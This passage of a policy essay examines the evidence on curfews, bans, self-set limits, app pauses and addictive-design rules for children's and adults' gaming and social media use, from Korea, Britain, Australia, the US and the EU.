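The mandatory shutdown ended on 1 January 2022, leaving only the opt-in "game time selection system" (Han, 2021, *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022*). Under-18s or their parents can use it to ask for a game to be unavailable at times they choose. Uptake has been low, as it is for deposit limits. Across 40 games, the share of eligible players who used the system in each game ranged from 1 to 28 percent, according to Culture Ministry figures in Niche Gamer's *South Korea Ends Midnight Gaming Curfew for Under 16s*. One Korean evaluation, *A Study on the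 effect of the policy of online game shutdown*, found that neither system affected how long young people played.

### Three restrictions in British homes

In May 2026, 231 British families with a child aged 13 to 17 tried one of three restrictions on social media for a month, while another 78 changed nothing. The research company Savanta interviewed the families before and after the trial for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT published the results in July in *Social media restriction pilots* (2026).

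One group had 15 minutes a day on each app, another had no access between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., and a third group deleted the apps. The restrictions covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not WhatsApp or YouTube. Parents enforced the restrictions with the controls on the child's phone.

| Restriction | Kept to it fully | Kept to it with small changes | Did not keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
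| 15 minutes per app | 32 of 75 (43%) | 28 | 15 |
| Curfew, 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 53 of 81 (65%) | 23 | 5 |
| Apps removed | 51 of 73 (70%) | 19 | 3 |

These figures don't show that teenagers find it easier to give up social media than to ration it. Savanta explained all the options to families and put each family in the group it felt most comfortable with, so those who agreed to delete the apps may have been unusually determined. Some families later followed the rules of a different group. Nobody monitored the phones, and families could earn a £20 bonus for completing the trial, which gave them some reason to overstate how well they had done.

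The interviews are more useful for understanding how each restriction worked at home. The 15-minute limit made many teenagers ration their time and choose messages over scrolling. But it cut them off in the middle of conversations and revision videos, and parents faced constant requests for more time. Some parents mistakenly set 15 minutes for all the apps together, which made the limit much stricter.

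The curfew caused the fewest arguments because it was automatic and did not restrict daytime use. It also had the most consistent reported benefit. Teenagers said they fell asleep sooner and felt less tired, although many crammed their messaging into the time before 9 p.m. and caught up in the morning. Some families already had a similar bedtime rule and noticed little change. Families with the curfew were the most likely to say they would keep their restriction, often with a later cut-off.

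Removing the apps brought the strongest reports of calm, concentration and time with family, but it also disrupted social life the most. Many teenagers arrange their social lives on Snapchat, and few had their friends' numbers for WhatsApp. One 16-year-old felt "chronically out of the loop". Parents described a first week of anger and distress, which some compared to withdrawal. Several families restored an app because the child needed it for revision or to arrange the walk to school. Most saw deletion as a useful reset but too extreme to keep up.

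As in China, teenagers who used less social media did not always spend less time on screens. Teenagers in all three groups moved to television, games or YouTube, and some opened the blocked apps on a laptop or an old phone. One parent who had expected their daughter to use her phone less said the time "just transferred to other places".

The study was qualitative, and DSIT presents it as exploratory. It can show what families noticed and where a rule failed, but not how much more anyone slept or whether the restriction was the cause. The month included a school holiday with good weather, and many of the teenagers had exams. The participants also gave up social media while their friends kept it, which probably made them feel more isolated than they would under a rule for everyone.

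### Bans for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, a maximum the government plans to double. Children and parents face no penalties.

So far, Australia's ban has reduced account ownership more than use. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, while the share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant reductions on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

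The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that most children in the survey used social media as often as before the ban, while their parents knew less about what they were doing. Children may have begun to hide their use, in which case the ban has made parental supervision harder. The evidence for these changes is limited because the second survey covered only 803 children and there was no comparison group outside the ban.

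eSafety blames weak age checks and is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Most children who had accounts before the ban had either kept them or opened new ones by March. Legal challenges to the ban were due for hearing in November, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

Enforcement may have improved since the survey. By 30 November 2026, Meta had blocked 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s, according to GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia's under-16 rule* (2026). About a million of these blocks came after the first wave in December 2025. But the total could include several accounts from the same child, who might have one on each service, open another after being blocked, and still be online after losing all three.

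Britain announced a similar ban in June 2026. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's plan, would stop social media companies from serving under-16s, with rigorous age checks, and restrict some functions by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. It would also keep under-18s off chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content. In the consultation, nine in ten parents supported a ban for under-16s, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. However, the respondents were not a random sample, and the young people's answer falls short of support for a complete ban. The plan gives no start date, so the available evidence on compliance comes from Australia.

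That evidence weakens the strongest argument for a universal ban, which is that children don't miss out by not having Snapchat if nobody else in their class has it. When four in five children still use social media, a child who obeys the ban is in much the same position as the British teenagers who gave it up alone.

### Guardianship and coercion

All of these limits are coercive in that they remove an option from children who have not agreed to lose it. The usual defence is that a child's agreement isn't required. Parents decide when a seven-year-old goes to bed, and few people think this wrongs the child, who cannot yet weigh a late night against the next day at school. On this view, a limit is legitimate guardianship if it serves the child's interests, including an interest in becoming an adult who can make their own decisions.

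A limit that relies on this defence must benefit the child. The case for the British curfew is reasonable, because families reported better sleep with modest social drawbacks. The case for China's 2021 rule is weaker, because it removes nearly all legal online play and the best available study found no detectable gain in learning or health. The rule may help a minority of dependent children whose improvement does not show in the average, but it restricts around 107 million young players to help those most likely to evade it.

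A guardian's authority should also shrink as the child grows up. Families in the British study thought that a rule could be reasonable at 13 but "draconian" at 17. China sets the same one-hour limit for a six-year-old and a 17-year-old and removes it entirely at 18, so teenagers get little practice at managing their own play before then. A limit that loosens each year, and that the teenager helps to set, would give them that practice. The 15-minute limit was unpopular, but it made some teenagers decide what they most wanted to use an app for, which deleting the app could not do.

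Children's need for limits doesn't by itself justify having the state set them. South Korea's shutdown law overrode parents who saw no harm in an occasional late game, while the system that replaced it lets families decide. *Status and problems of online game regulations for juvenile protection* (2015) accepts that compulsory state intervention may be justified, because problems with teenagers' gaming are unlikely to resolve on their own, but warns against excessive regulation.

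The best argument for state involvement is that parents find it hard to act alone. A father may wish that no 13-year-old used Snapchat but allow his daughter to use it because all her friends do. A common rule could give him what he wants. It would also spare him some arguments with her, which is why many British parents favoured an outside rule. But the rule would also bind parents who disagree with it, and it would help him only if most of her friends complied.

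A default limit that parents can lift would be a fair compromise for many purposes. The limit would apply to children whose parents do nothing, which avoids the low uptake of Korea's opt-in system, and parents who think their child can manage without it could remove it. This would work better for a night-time curfew than for a ban on accounts, since a child whose friends are all still on a platform loses much more from a ban than from a curfew.

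Whether limits on children are legitimate does not settle what governments or companies may do to adults. If the limits are legitimate, it is because children's judgement is still developing and someone else has authority to decide for them. Neither is true of a 40-year-old who plays until three in the morning, even if he is making a mistake. If the limits are wrong, it may be because they cut teenagers off from their friends or override their parents, and those objections don't apply when an adult asks for a 9 p.m. curfew on his own phone.

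Rules for minors also affect adults directly, because a company can't exclude children without checking everyone's age. In China, adults may play for as long as they like, but they still have to register with an identity document. This loss of privacy counts against an age limit, even if the limit is good for children.

Evidence from children is also a poor guide to how well adults would keep to a limit. In the British study, a parent usually held the passcode, and families complied best when both parents enforced the rule consistently. An adult who limits their own phone use normally knows the passcode and can lift the limit at any time.

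## Limits and pauses that phone users choose for themselves

Adults who want to spend less time on their phones can set a daily limit on an app, ask for a reminder after ten minutes of scrolling, or install a tool that makes them wait a few seconds before an app opens. No parent or regulator enforces these measures. Their effect depends on why people use their phones more than they meant to and how easily they can override the limit or pause.

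### Planning an hour and using ninety minutes

Suppose Maya is deciding on Monday how long to spend on social media on Tuesday evening. Each half hour will bring some enjoyment at the time and some tiredness on Wednesday, and she scores both in points.

| Half hour | Enjoyment on Tuesday | Cost on Wednesday | Net value, judged on Monday | Net value, judged on Tuesday evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
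| First | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 10 | −4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 14 | −10 | −3 |

On Monday, she weighs enjoyment and cost equally and plans to stop after 60 minutes. On Tuesday evening, present bias leads her to count the later cost at half its value, as it did for Dana with her deposit limit. The third half hour now seems worth having, so she stops after 90 minutes. Economists use β (beta) for the weight a person gives to all later costs and benefits. Hers is 0.5, and a person without present bias has a β of 1.

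If Maya sets a 60-minute limit on Monday, it blocks the third half hour and saves her 4 points, based on how she values her time on Monday. She will only want the limit if she foresees that she would otherwise go past 60 minutes. Economists call her "naive" if she expects to stop unaided and so sees no point in a limit. They call her "sophisticated" if she knows her own habits, and she may then even pay for a limit. *When Commitment Fails* explains that people who recognise their own inconsistency will pay to remove tempting options, but they lose flexibility. If a friend in trouble messages Maya after an hour, the third half hour might be worth 30 points instead of 6. A limit she can't lift would then make her lose 20 points, as much as it saves on five ordinary evenings.

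### Paying people to stop, and letting them set limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that measured this overuse. From March to July 2020, the economists studied 1,933 American adults, whom they recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use, so the participants had not come looking for help. Everyone installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The analysis covers Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day. The researchers call this social media use, although people also use browsers for many other things.

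The experiment had five three-week periods, the first of which measured ordinary use. At the start of the second, a random quarter of participants learned that they would be paid for using the six apps less during the third period. They would earn $2.50 for each hour below a benchmark based on their earlier use, up to $150.

Separately, a random 60 percent of participants could set a daily limit for each app from the start of the second period. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and an app closed when its time ran out. Of the participants offered limits, one in five could extend them immediately, three in five had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend them.

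Paying people to use an app less for three weeks tests whether their use is habitual. If using it less makes it easier to use it less afterwards, the reduction should last after the payments end. Letting people set limits on their own use tests for self-control problems, because someone who always does what they planned has no reason to restrict themselves.

| Outcome | Temporary payment | Self-set limits |
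|---|---|---|
| Fall in daily use while in force | 56 minutes (39%) | 22 minutes (16%) on average over 12 weeks |
| Persistence | 19 minutes in the three weeks after payment ended, 12 minutes in the next three | Still 19 minutes in the twelfth week |
| Time on other phone apps | No detectable change | Up 12 minutes a day |
| Wellbeing index | Up 0.09 standard deviations | Up 0.04 standard deviations, not statistically significant |

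About 89 percent of those offered the limits set at least one tight enough to have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such a limit in the last three weeks. Only 16 percent of the Australian betting customers described earlier used a deposit limit. The experiment's setup may explain much of the difference. In the surveys, participants said how long they would like to spend on each app, were shown how to set a limit, and were encouraged to enter the figure they had just given. Before the experiment, only 23 percent had said they were moderately or very interested in limits.

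Participants also valued the limits, giving up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, although about four in ten would not give up anything.

Applied strictly to people's earlier use, the limits would have cut it by 53 minutes a day. Use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people extended their time. They moved 12 of those minutes to other apps on the phone and, by their own estimates, about 4 to the same services on other devices. If these figures are right, total screen time fell by only about 6 minutes a day. Some participants may still have moved their time to things they valued more, since participants had said they wanted much less Facebook but slightly more music and podcasts.

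The effects on wellbeing were small. A rise of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Most of the improvement was in concentration and distraction, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The payment's effect is also less certain when the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

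Both treatments reduced signs of compulsive use, such as staying on the phone longer than intended or losing sleep because of it. On an index combining all the survey measures, the effects were two to three times larger among people who started with a stronger wish to cut down or more symptoms of addiction. These results matter more for judging an intervention against dependence than the average minutes saved.

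### Where the 31 percent comes from

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. People who could set limits cut their use by only about half that much. The rest of the estimate comes from a model that combines the results of the limits and the payment.

In the model, a person keeps using an app until a further minute no longer seems worth it. This gives the central equation:

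**use = (taste + habit + temptation − price) ÷ slope**

Taste is the value the person sees in the apps when planning ahead. Habit is the pull of past use. Temptation is extra value that appears only in the moment, and it has much the same effect as Maya's present bias. The slope measures how quickly further use loses its value. In the paper's symbols, the equation is x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / (−η), where s is a stock of past use that builds up and fades.

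The estimate takes three steps.

1. Measure habit from the payment. Use was 56 minutes lower while the payment lasted and 19 minutes lower in the next period, so each minute cut in one period removes about 0.34 minutes in the next. The later fall from 19 to 12 minutes implies that about 30 percent of the habit stock survives from one period to the next. One minute cut now therefore removes 0.34 minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after and 0.03 in the one after that, for a total of about 0.49.

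2. Measure temptation from the limits. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model assumes that they removed temptation entirely, so 24.3 minutes is the immediate effect of temptation on use. Since a price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, a cut of 24.3 minutes corresponds to a price of about $1.09 an hour. A tax at that rate would bring use down to what people would have chosen for themselves in advance.

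3. Let the habit adjust. If people permanently use the apps for 24 minutes less, their habit weakens and use falls by about another 12 minutes. That weakens the habit again and removes about 6 more, and so on. The total is:

**long-run effect = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day**

Dividing 48 by the original 153 minutes gives 31 percent.

The third step is the least certain. If weakening habits doubled the effect of removing temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown during the experiment, but it shrank from 24 minutes to 19. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Without the habit adjustment, the estimate is 16 percent, which is the safer figure for the limits' effect over three months.

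The size of the adjustment is also uncertain because the confidence intervals for the habit estimates are wide. If the total of later effects were 0.35 instead of 0.49, the long-run effect would be 37 minutes, or 24 percent of use. If it were 0.6, the effect would be 61 minutes, or 40 percent.

The second step could err in either direction. Many people extended their limits, so some temptation probably remained, which would make the true effect larger. Some participants may also have set strict limits because the surveys encouraged them to, which would make it smaller. The model does not account for time that moved to other devices. The researchers tried 19 alternative versions of the estimate, and in most of them self-control problems accounted for more use than in the original.

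Another assumption is that people ignore how today's use strengthens tomorrow's habit, and the experiment supports this fairly well. Participants who knew a payment was coming could have made it easier to earn by cutting down early, but they cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day in the three weeks beforehand, mostly at the start of that period. They seem to have understood the habit without acting on it, since they predicted quite accurately that the payment would have lasting effects.

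The model also assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate. The participants were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults in general, and the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the population more closely.

Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The 31 percent is a share of time, so it does not mean that three in ten users are dependent.

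The brief puts the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would give up for the limits. Across the United States, the loss comes to roughly $20 billion a year. Estimates of the value that users get from individual platforms are higher, from $50 billion to over $300 billion, so the loss from overuse does not mean that people would be better off without social media.

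Because people differ so much, the brief favours tools that they can fit to their own needs over uniform restrictions. Governments could require companies to prompt users to set limits, or to switch on default limits that users can adjust or turn off. It is hard to decide how firm a limit should be, because people may abandon one they can't relax, but one they can lift instantly restrains them very little. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly allow an immediate override. A short wait may be a good compromise if temptation fades within minutes. Gambling limits work in a similar way, with longer delays before they loosen. The researchers have not yet published their comparison of the different delays.

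### A pause before the app opens

The phone app "one sec" adds a pause when users try to open apps they have selected. It shows an animation, usually for about six seconds, and then lets them choose whether to continue or leave.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users abandoned 36 percent of their attempts to open a target app after one sec made them pause. By the sixth week, they also made 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first.

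Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57 percent. For every 100 attempts users made to open the apps in the first week, they made 63 in the sixth and final week, and about 43 of those led to an opened app. Users abandoned roughly a third of their attempts in that final week, but most of the reduction came from users making fewer attempts. They also reported spending less time on the apps and being more satisfied with their use.

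The study's main weakness is that it had no control group and compared users only with their own first week. People often install such a tool when their use is unusually high, and some would have cut down anyway, as with gamblers who join a self-exclusion register. Time spent may also have fallen less than the number of openings, since someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time. Riedel, one of the three researchers, developed the app, according to TIME.

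A separate online experiment with 500 people used social media video clips to test which parts of the pause reduce viewing. The option to leave reduced it the most. The delay also reduced it, but a message asking people to think about their choice did not. This is encouraging for autonomy, because the most effective part offers users a choice and the delay is only a small inconvenience.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) studied the pause over a longer time in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*. They analysed 1.3 million attempts by 1,039 existing users, who had used the tool for an average of 13 weeks. Attempts fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Users abandoned 33 percent of attempts overall, but this share also fell over time.

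Users' comments support two explanations for the decline. Some said they had stopped opening apps mindlessly, so when they did open one they had a reason to continue. Another said "my brain has gotten used to the waiting", which had made the pause redundant. The records can't show which explanation is right, because in both cases they show only that the user chose to continue.

About 27 percent of users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records. The researchers interpret these gaps as breaks from the tool, which fits the rise in attempts to open apps just before them. However, a person who did not open Instagram for a weekend would leave the same gap. The study also recruited people through a banner inside the tool, so it missed anyone who had already deleted it.

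### Newer trials and abandoned tools

A small randomised trial of dismissible reminders found a fall in use but no clear improvement in problematic use. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 iPhone users either to the app Wellspent or to no intervention. Wellspent users chose their own time limits and the tone of the reminders. When a session ran too long, a full-screen message asked whether they wanted to stop, but they could always continue.

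The researchers estimate that Wellspent reduced daily time on the user's most problematic app by 29 minutes. This estimate is uncertain because only 45 people supplied usable screen-time data. The Wellspent group also started higher, at 77 minutes a day compared with 59 in the other group, so some of its fall to 46 minutes may have been a return to normal. Scores on the trial's main outcome, a scale of problematic social media use, did not improve significantly, and neither did people's confidence that they could regulate their use. Scores on a single question about problematic smartphone use did improve.

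The trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A companion paper, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, also found no significant overall effect on wellbeing, mood or stress, though stress fell among people whose phone use was more problematic at the start.

Wellspent users stopped within a minute after 33 percent of reminders, whereas the gambling pop-up described earlier ended about 1 percent of long sessions. This comparison overstates Wellspent's advantage. The 33 percent is a share of reminders, not sessions, and each user received roughly 80 reminders per day, with some complaining that bugs caused repeated messages. Wellspent users had also asked for the reminders, while the gamblers had not asked for the pop-up.

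Other reminders lost their effect quickly. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested iPhone prompts that were easy to dismiss, and old patterns of use began to return after a few days. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a smartwatch intervention that reduced screen time at first, but the reduction shrank over two weeks. It also cites a systematic review in which strong lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users.

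Even people who keep a tool installed may stop it from working. Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, studied 472 people who still checked in daily with Detox, an app that briefly blocks other apps after long use. More than half (252) had turned the blocking off or set its threshold so high that it never took effect. Some gamblers similarly set deposit limits far above anything they would deposit.

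The researchers randomly chose 138 of the 252 people and prompted them to turn the feature back on, with a one-minute block after ten minutes of use, and 46 percent accepted. Among those who accepted, the daily share who reached a block rose over the next week by 36 percentage points relative to the unprompted group. Those who declined did not differ significantly from the unprompted group, so the average effect across everyone prompted was probably about 17 points. These figures measure how often the block took effect, and the trial does not establish that people spent less time on their phones.

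Few studies have tested stronger measures. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* reviewed 32 studies, of which only five used friction and four used blocking or removal.

### Volunteers and everyone else

Someone who downloads "one sec" has already decided to cut down, chosen the apps that cause trouble and accepted the annoyance of a pause. The pause reminds them of that decision. For someone content with their use, the pause is only an obstacle, and they have little reason to choose the option to leave.

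An imposed tool can also provoke resistance. According to *Gradual Interventions*, outside restrictions threaten people's sense of freedom, and users frequently dismiss timers, disable reminders or abandon lockout apps because they feel too controlled. A platform that turns on a time limit for all its teenage users should expect some of them to resist it.

The average effect could shrink if a phone maker added a pause for everyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that one user in five resembles the volunteers and opens the target apps 57 percent less, while the other four open them 10 percent less. If all of them started with the same number of openings, the total would fall by about 19 percent, a third of the effect among volunteers. The pause might still help the people who want help just as much.

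Allcott and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to what would happen if phone makers offered limits widely, because its participants did not sign up for a self-control tool and the 22-minute average includes people who were offered limits but never set any. But fewer than 1 percent of those who saw the advertisements clicked on them, and participants had to let researchers record their screen time. The researchers also expect that the limits would have had a smaller effect without the guided setup. Above all, participants chose whether to have a limit and how strict to make it, so the experiment provides no estimate of the effect of limits imposed by someone else.

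### How much the user decides

These tools do well on the first three questions. The user chooses the restriction, can undo it, and knows what it is for. Undoing it takes a few seconds with "one sec", while changes to the limits in the experiment took effect the next day. Participants in the experiment could also opt out of the limits permanently, and about 4 percent did. This freedom makes the tools easy to justify, but it also means they give weak protection to someone determined to keep using an app.

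The fourth question is whether the tool serves a goal the person endorses. Accepting a restriction is imperfect evidence that someone needs or wants it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that committed them to going to the gym. Many accepted, and they exercised more, but their decisions to accept partly reflected mistaken beliefs and noise in how they valued the contracts.

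The phone limits provide stronger evidence, because people kept them for weeks, gave up money for them, and set stricter ones if they had more symptoms of addiction. Their phone use also moved closer to what they called ideal. But 42 percent of participants had said at the start that they used their phones the right amount. The survey led everyone through setting a limit, which may have given these people a new goal as well as helping them meet one they already had.

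If a phone maker or a law imposed the pause, the answer to the first question would change even though the screen looked the same. The burden would be slight, since users in the long follow-up tried to open their target apps about 13 or 14 times a day, and a six-second pause each time would add up to around 80 seconds. That falls well short of coercion, but whoever imposed the pause would still owe contented users a reason for it. A pause that was on by default but could be turned off permanently would reach people who never install such a tool, and everyone else could remove it with a single visit to the settings.

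## Default settings and addictive features on social platforms

People who install a pause or a limit on their phone have already decided to cut down. Social media companies can reach everyone else by changing the default settings or the product itself, for example by removing infinite scroll, which loads more posts as the user nears the end of the feed, or autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap. Companies have mostly added time limits and kept these features. European regulators now want the features changed too.

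### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023 TikTok announced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for every user under 18. When the time runs out, the user has to enter a passcode to keep watching. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 know the code and can also turn the limit off in the settings, so for them it is effectively a reminder that briefly interrupts them. Children under 13 use a separate version of the app, where a parent has to enter the code to allow another 30 minutes.

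TikTok's own test found that its default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers had almost no effect on how long they used the app. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4 percent, according to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general and reported by NPR in October 2024. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, so the default achieved at most about 3 percent of the reduction possible with full compliance.

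According to the same documents, a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent, and the company planned to judge the feature partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in TikTok. TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted selectively from outdated documents. This objection may be fair for the manager's remark, but it does little to account for the two averages.

As with South Korea's shutdown, a few teenagers may have benefited even though the average change was small. The figures don't show whether any did, or whether those who stopped had wanted to.

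The adults who set their own limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut their use by 22 minutes a day, much more than TikTok's teenagers did. TikTok, by contrast, chose the limit for its teenagers and let all of them continue past it immediately. Either difference, or the users' age, could explain TikTok's weaker result.

Instagram introduced a similar package, called Teen Accounts, in September 2024. Teenagers get a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes a day, and the app mutes notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta, Instagram's owner, said in April 2025 that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. Meta's own figure doesn't show whether they spent less time on the app, because teenagers can keep the default settings but dismiss the reminder and continue scrolling.

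### The European cases

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The article on risk assessment does not mention addictive design, but DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points to a passage in the act's preamble that recognises risks from interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

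In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached it. The finding sets out the Commission's case, and TikTok can respond before any final decision. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission concludes that TikTok's time management tools do not seem to help users control their use, because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". Parental controls may not work either, since parents need time and skill to set them up.

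The Commission considers that TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen time breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommendations. Of these measures, only the breaks resemble the tools TikTok already offers.

The Commission made a similar finding against Meta in July 2026. According to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026), the Commission again objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health. Both companies were still under investigation in early November, as Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reports.

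TikTok disputes the idea of "addictive design" and prefers the term "persuasive design" in its response to an EU consultation on consumer law, which *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* summarises. It argues that the science of digital addiction is still developing and that screen time alone is a poor measure of harm. But it supports requiring services to assess and reduce the risk of overuse, in proportion to their size and audience.

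TikTok is right about screen time, since heavy use is not the same as dependence. But the Commission also accuses it of disregarding how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These are better signs of a loss of control than total minutes, although a teenager happily watching videos at 1 a.m. in the school holidays could show them too. Asking users whether they had meant to stop sooner would be a more direct test of lost control.

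### What happens when a feature goes

Few experiments have removed an engagement feature from a real service, and most of those are small. Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, studied 76 American Netflix users. Disabling autoplay significantly reduced their daily viewing and session length. Participants were divided over whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, so a rule removing it for everyone would have taken away something many of them liked. The effect could also differ for short videos, because a TikTok user without autoplay would have to decide whether to keep watching every minute or so, rather than once an episode.

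No comparable trial has isolated infinite scroll, but one study removed the whole feed. Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020), in *I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted*, randomly assigned 58 university students to use Facebook for two weeks without its news feed, with reminders of their goals, or with only a different background colour. Removing the feed and adding reminders both helped students stay on task, but the reminders often annoyed them, and some students without a feed worried about missing information.

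The largest experiment changed the order of posts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study about 23,000 consenting Facebook users for three months in late 2020. Half kept the usual personalised feed, and the others saw the newest posts first. The personalised group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the chronological group spent 37 percent more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21 percent less time there than the personalised group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). This effect was far larger than that of TikTok's prompt, and it didn't depend on users' self-control. However, the chronological feed also showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, and because the study was about politics, it can't show whether users would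 have regretted the extra time on Facebook.

Removing all notifications may be worse than removing some. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who received notifications in three batches a day reported better moods, less stress and more control over their phones than those who received them as usual. Those who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing out. A sensible default would therefore keep messages from friends and drop alerts that exist only to bring the user back.

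### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate bill on protecting minors online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

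Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, which reward people for using a service every day. A leaked draft also included notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, as Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports. The article applies both to features designed to encourage compulsive use and to those a company could reasonably foresee would encourage it, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). Intending autoplay as a convenience would therefore not exempt a company.

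For adults these features can start switched on, but the service must let users switch them off. Minors get stricter protection, some of it from the KIDS Act:

| Feature | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks | May start on, with an off switch | Safer defaults proposed in the KIDS Act |
| Paid loot boxes (random prizes in games) | Allowed, but players can disable them | Banned |
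| Virtual currencies in games | Allowed, with the real-money value shown | Off unless a parent approves |

Two other provisions would make the off switch harder to undermine. The summary of the proposal in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) includes a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its digital rules. The proposal also blacklists repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An app that asked users every evening whether they wanted to turn autoplay back on would probably break that rule.

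Consumer law usually protects decisions about buying things, but that protection would do little for someone scrolling through a free app. The proposal therefore states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Sibony and colleagues explain that this clarifies how regulators should interpret the existing law.

The proposal also covers chatbots. Eastmoney reports that the draft gives users a right to switch off features of AI systems that simulate a human relationship to encourage continued interaction. A companion chatbot's plea not to leave would be an example. It is less clear how the right would apply to an app whose whole appeal is a simulated relationship. A company might be able to comply by removing the pleas but keeping the character, which would suit users who value the companion but don't want pressure to stay.

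The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to any engaging medium, including books and television.

The first objection is stronger against calling these features addictive than against letting users turn them off. A viewer who would rather choose each video has a good enough reason to turn autoplay off, whether or not they have been diagnosed with an addiction. The second objection is harder to answer. Autoplay and streaks prolong use regardless of content, whereas a novel holds its readers because they like the story. But a personalised feed does both, since it keeps people watching largely by finding videos they enjoy. A regulator would have to decide how much of that serves users and how much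 pressures them.

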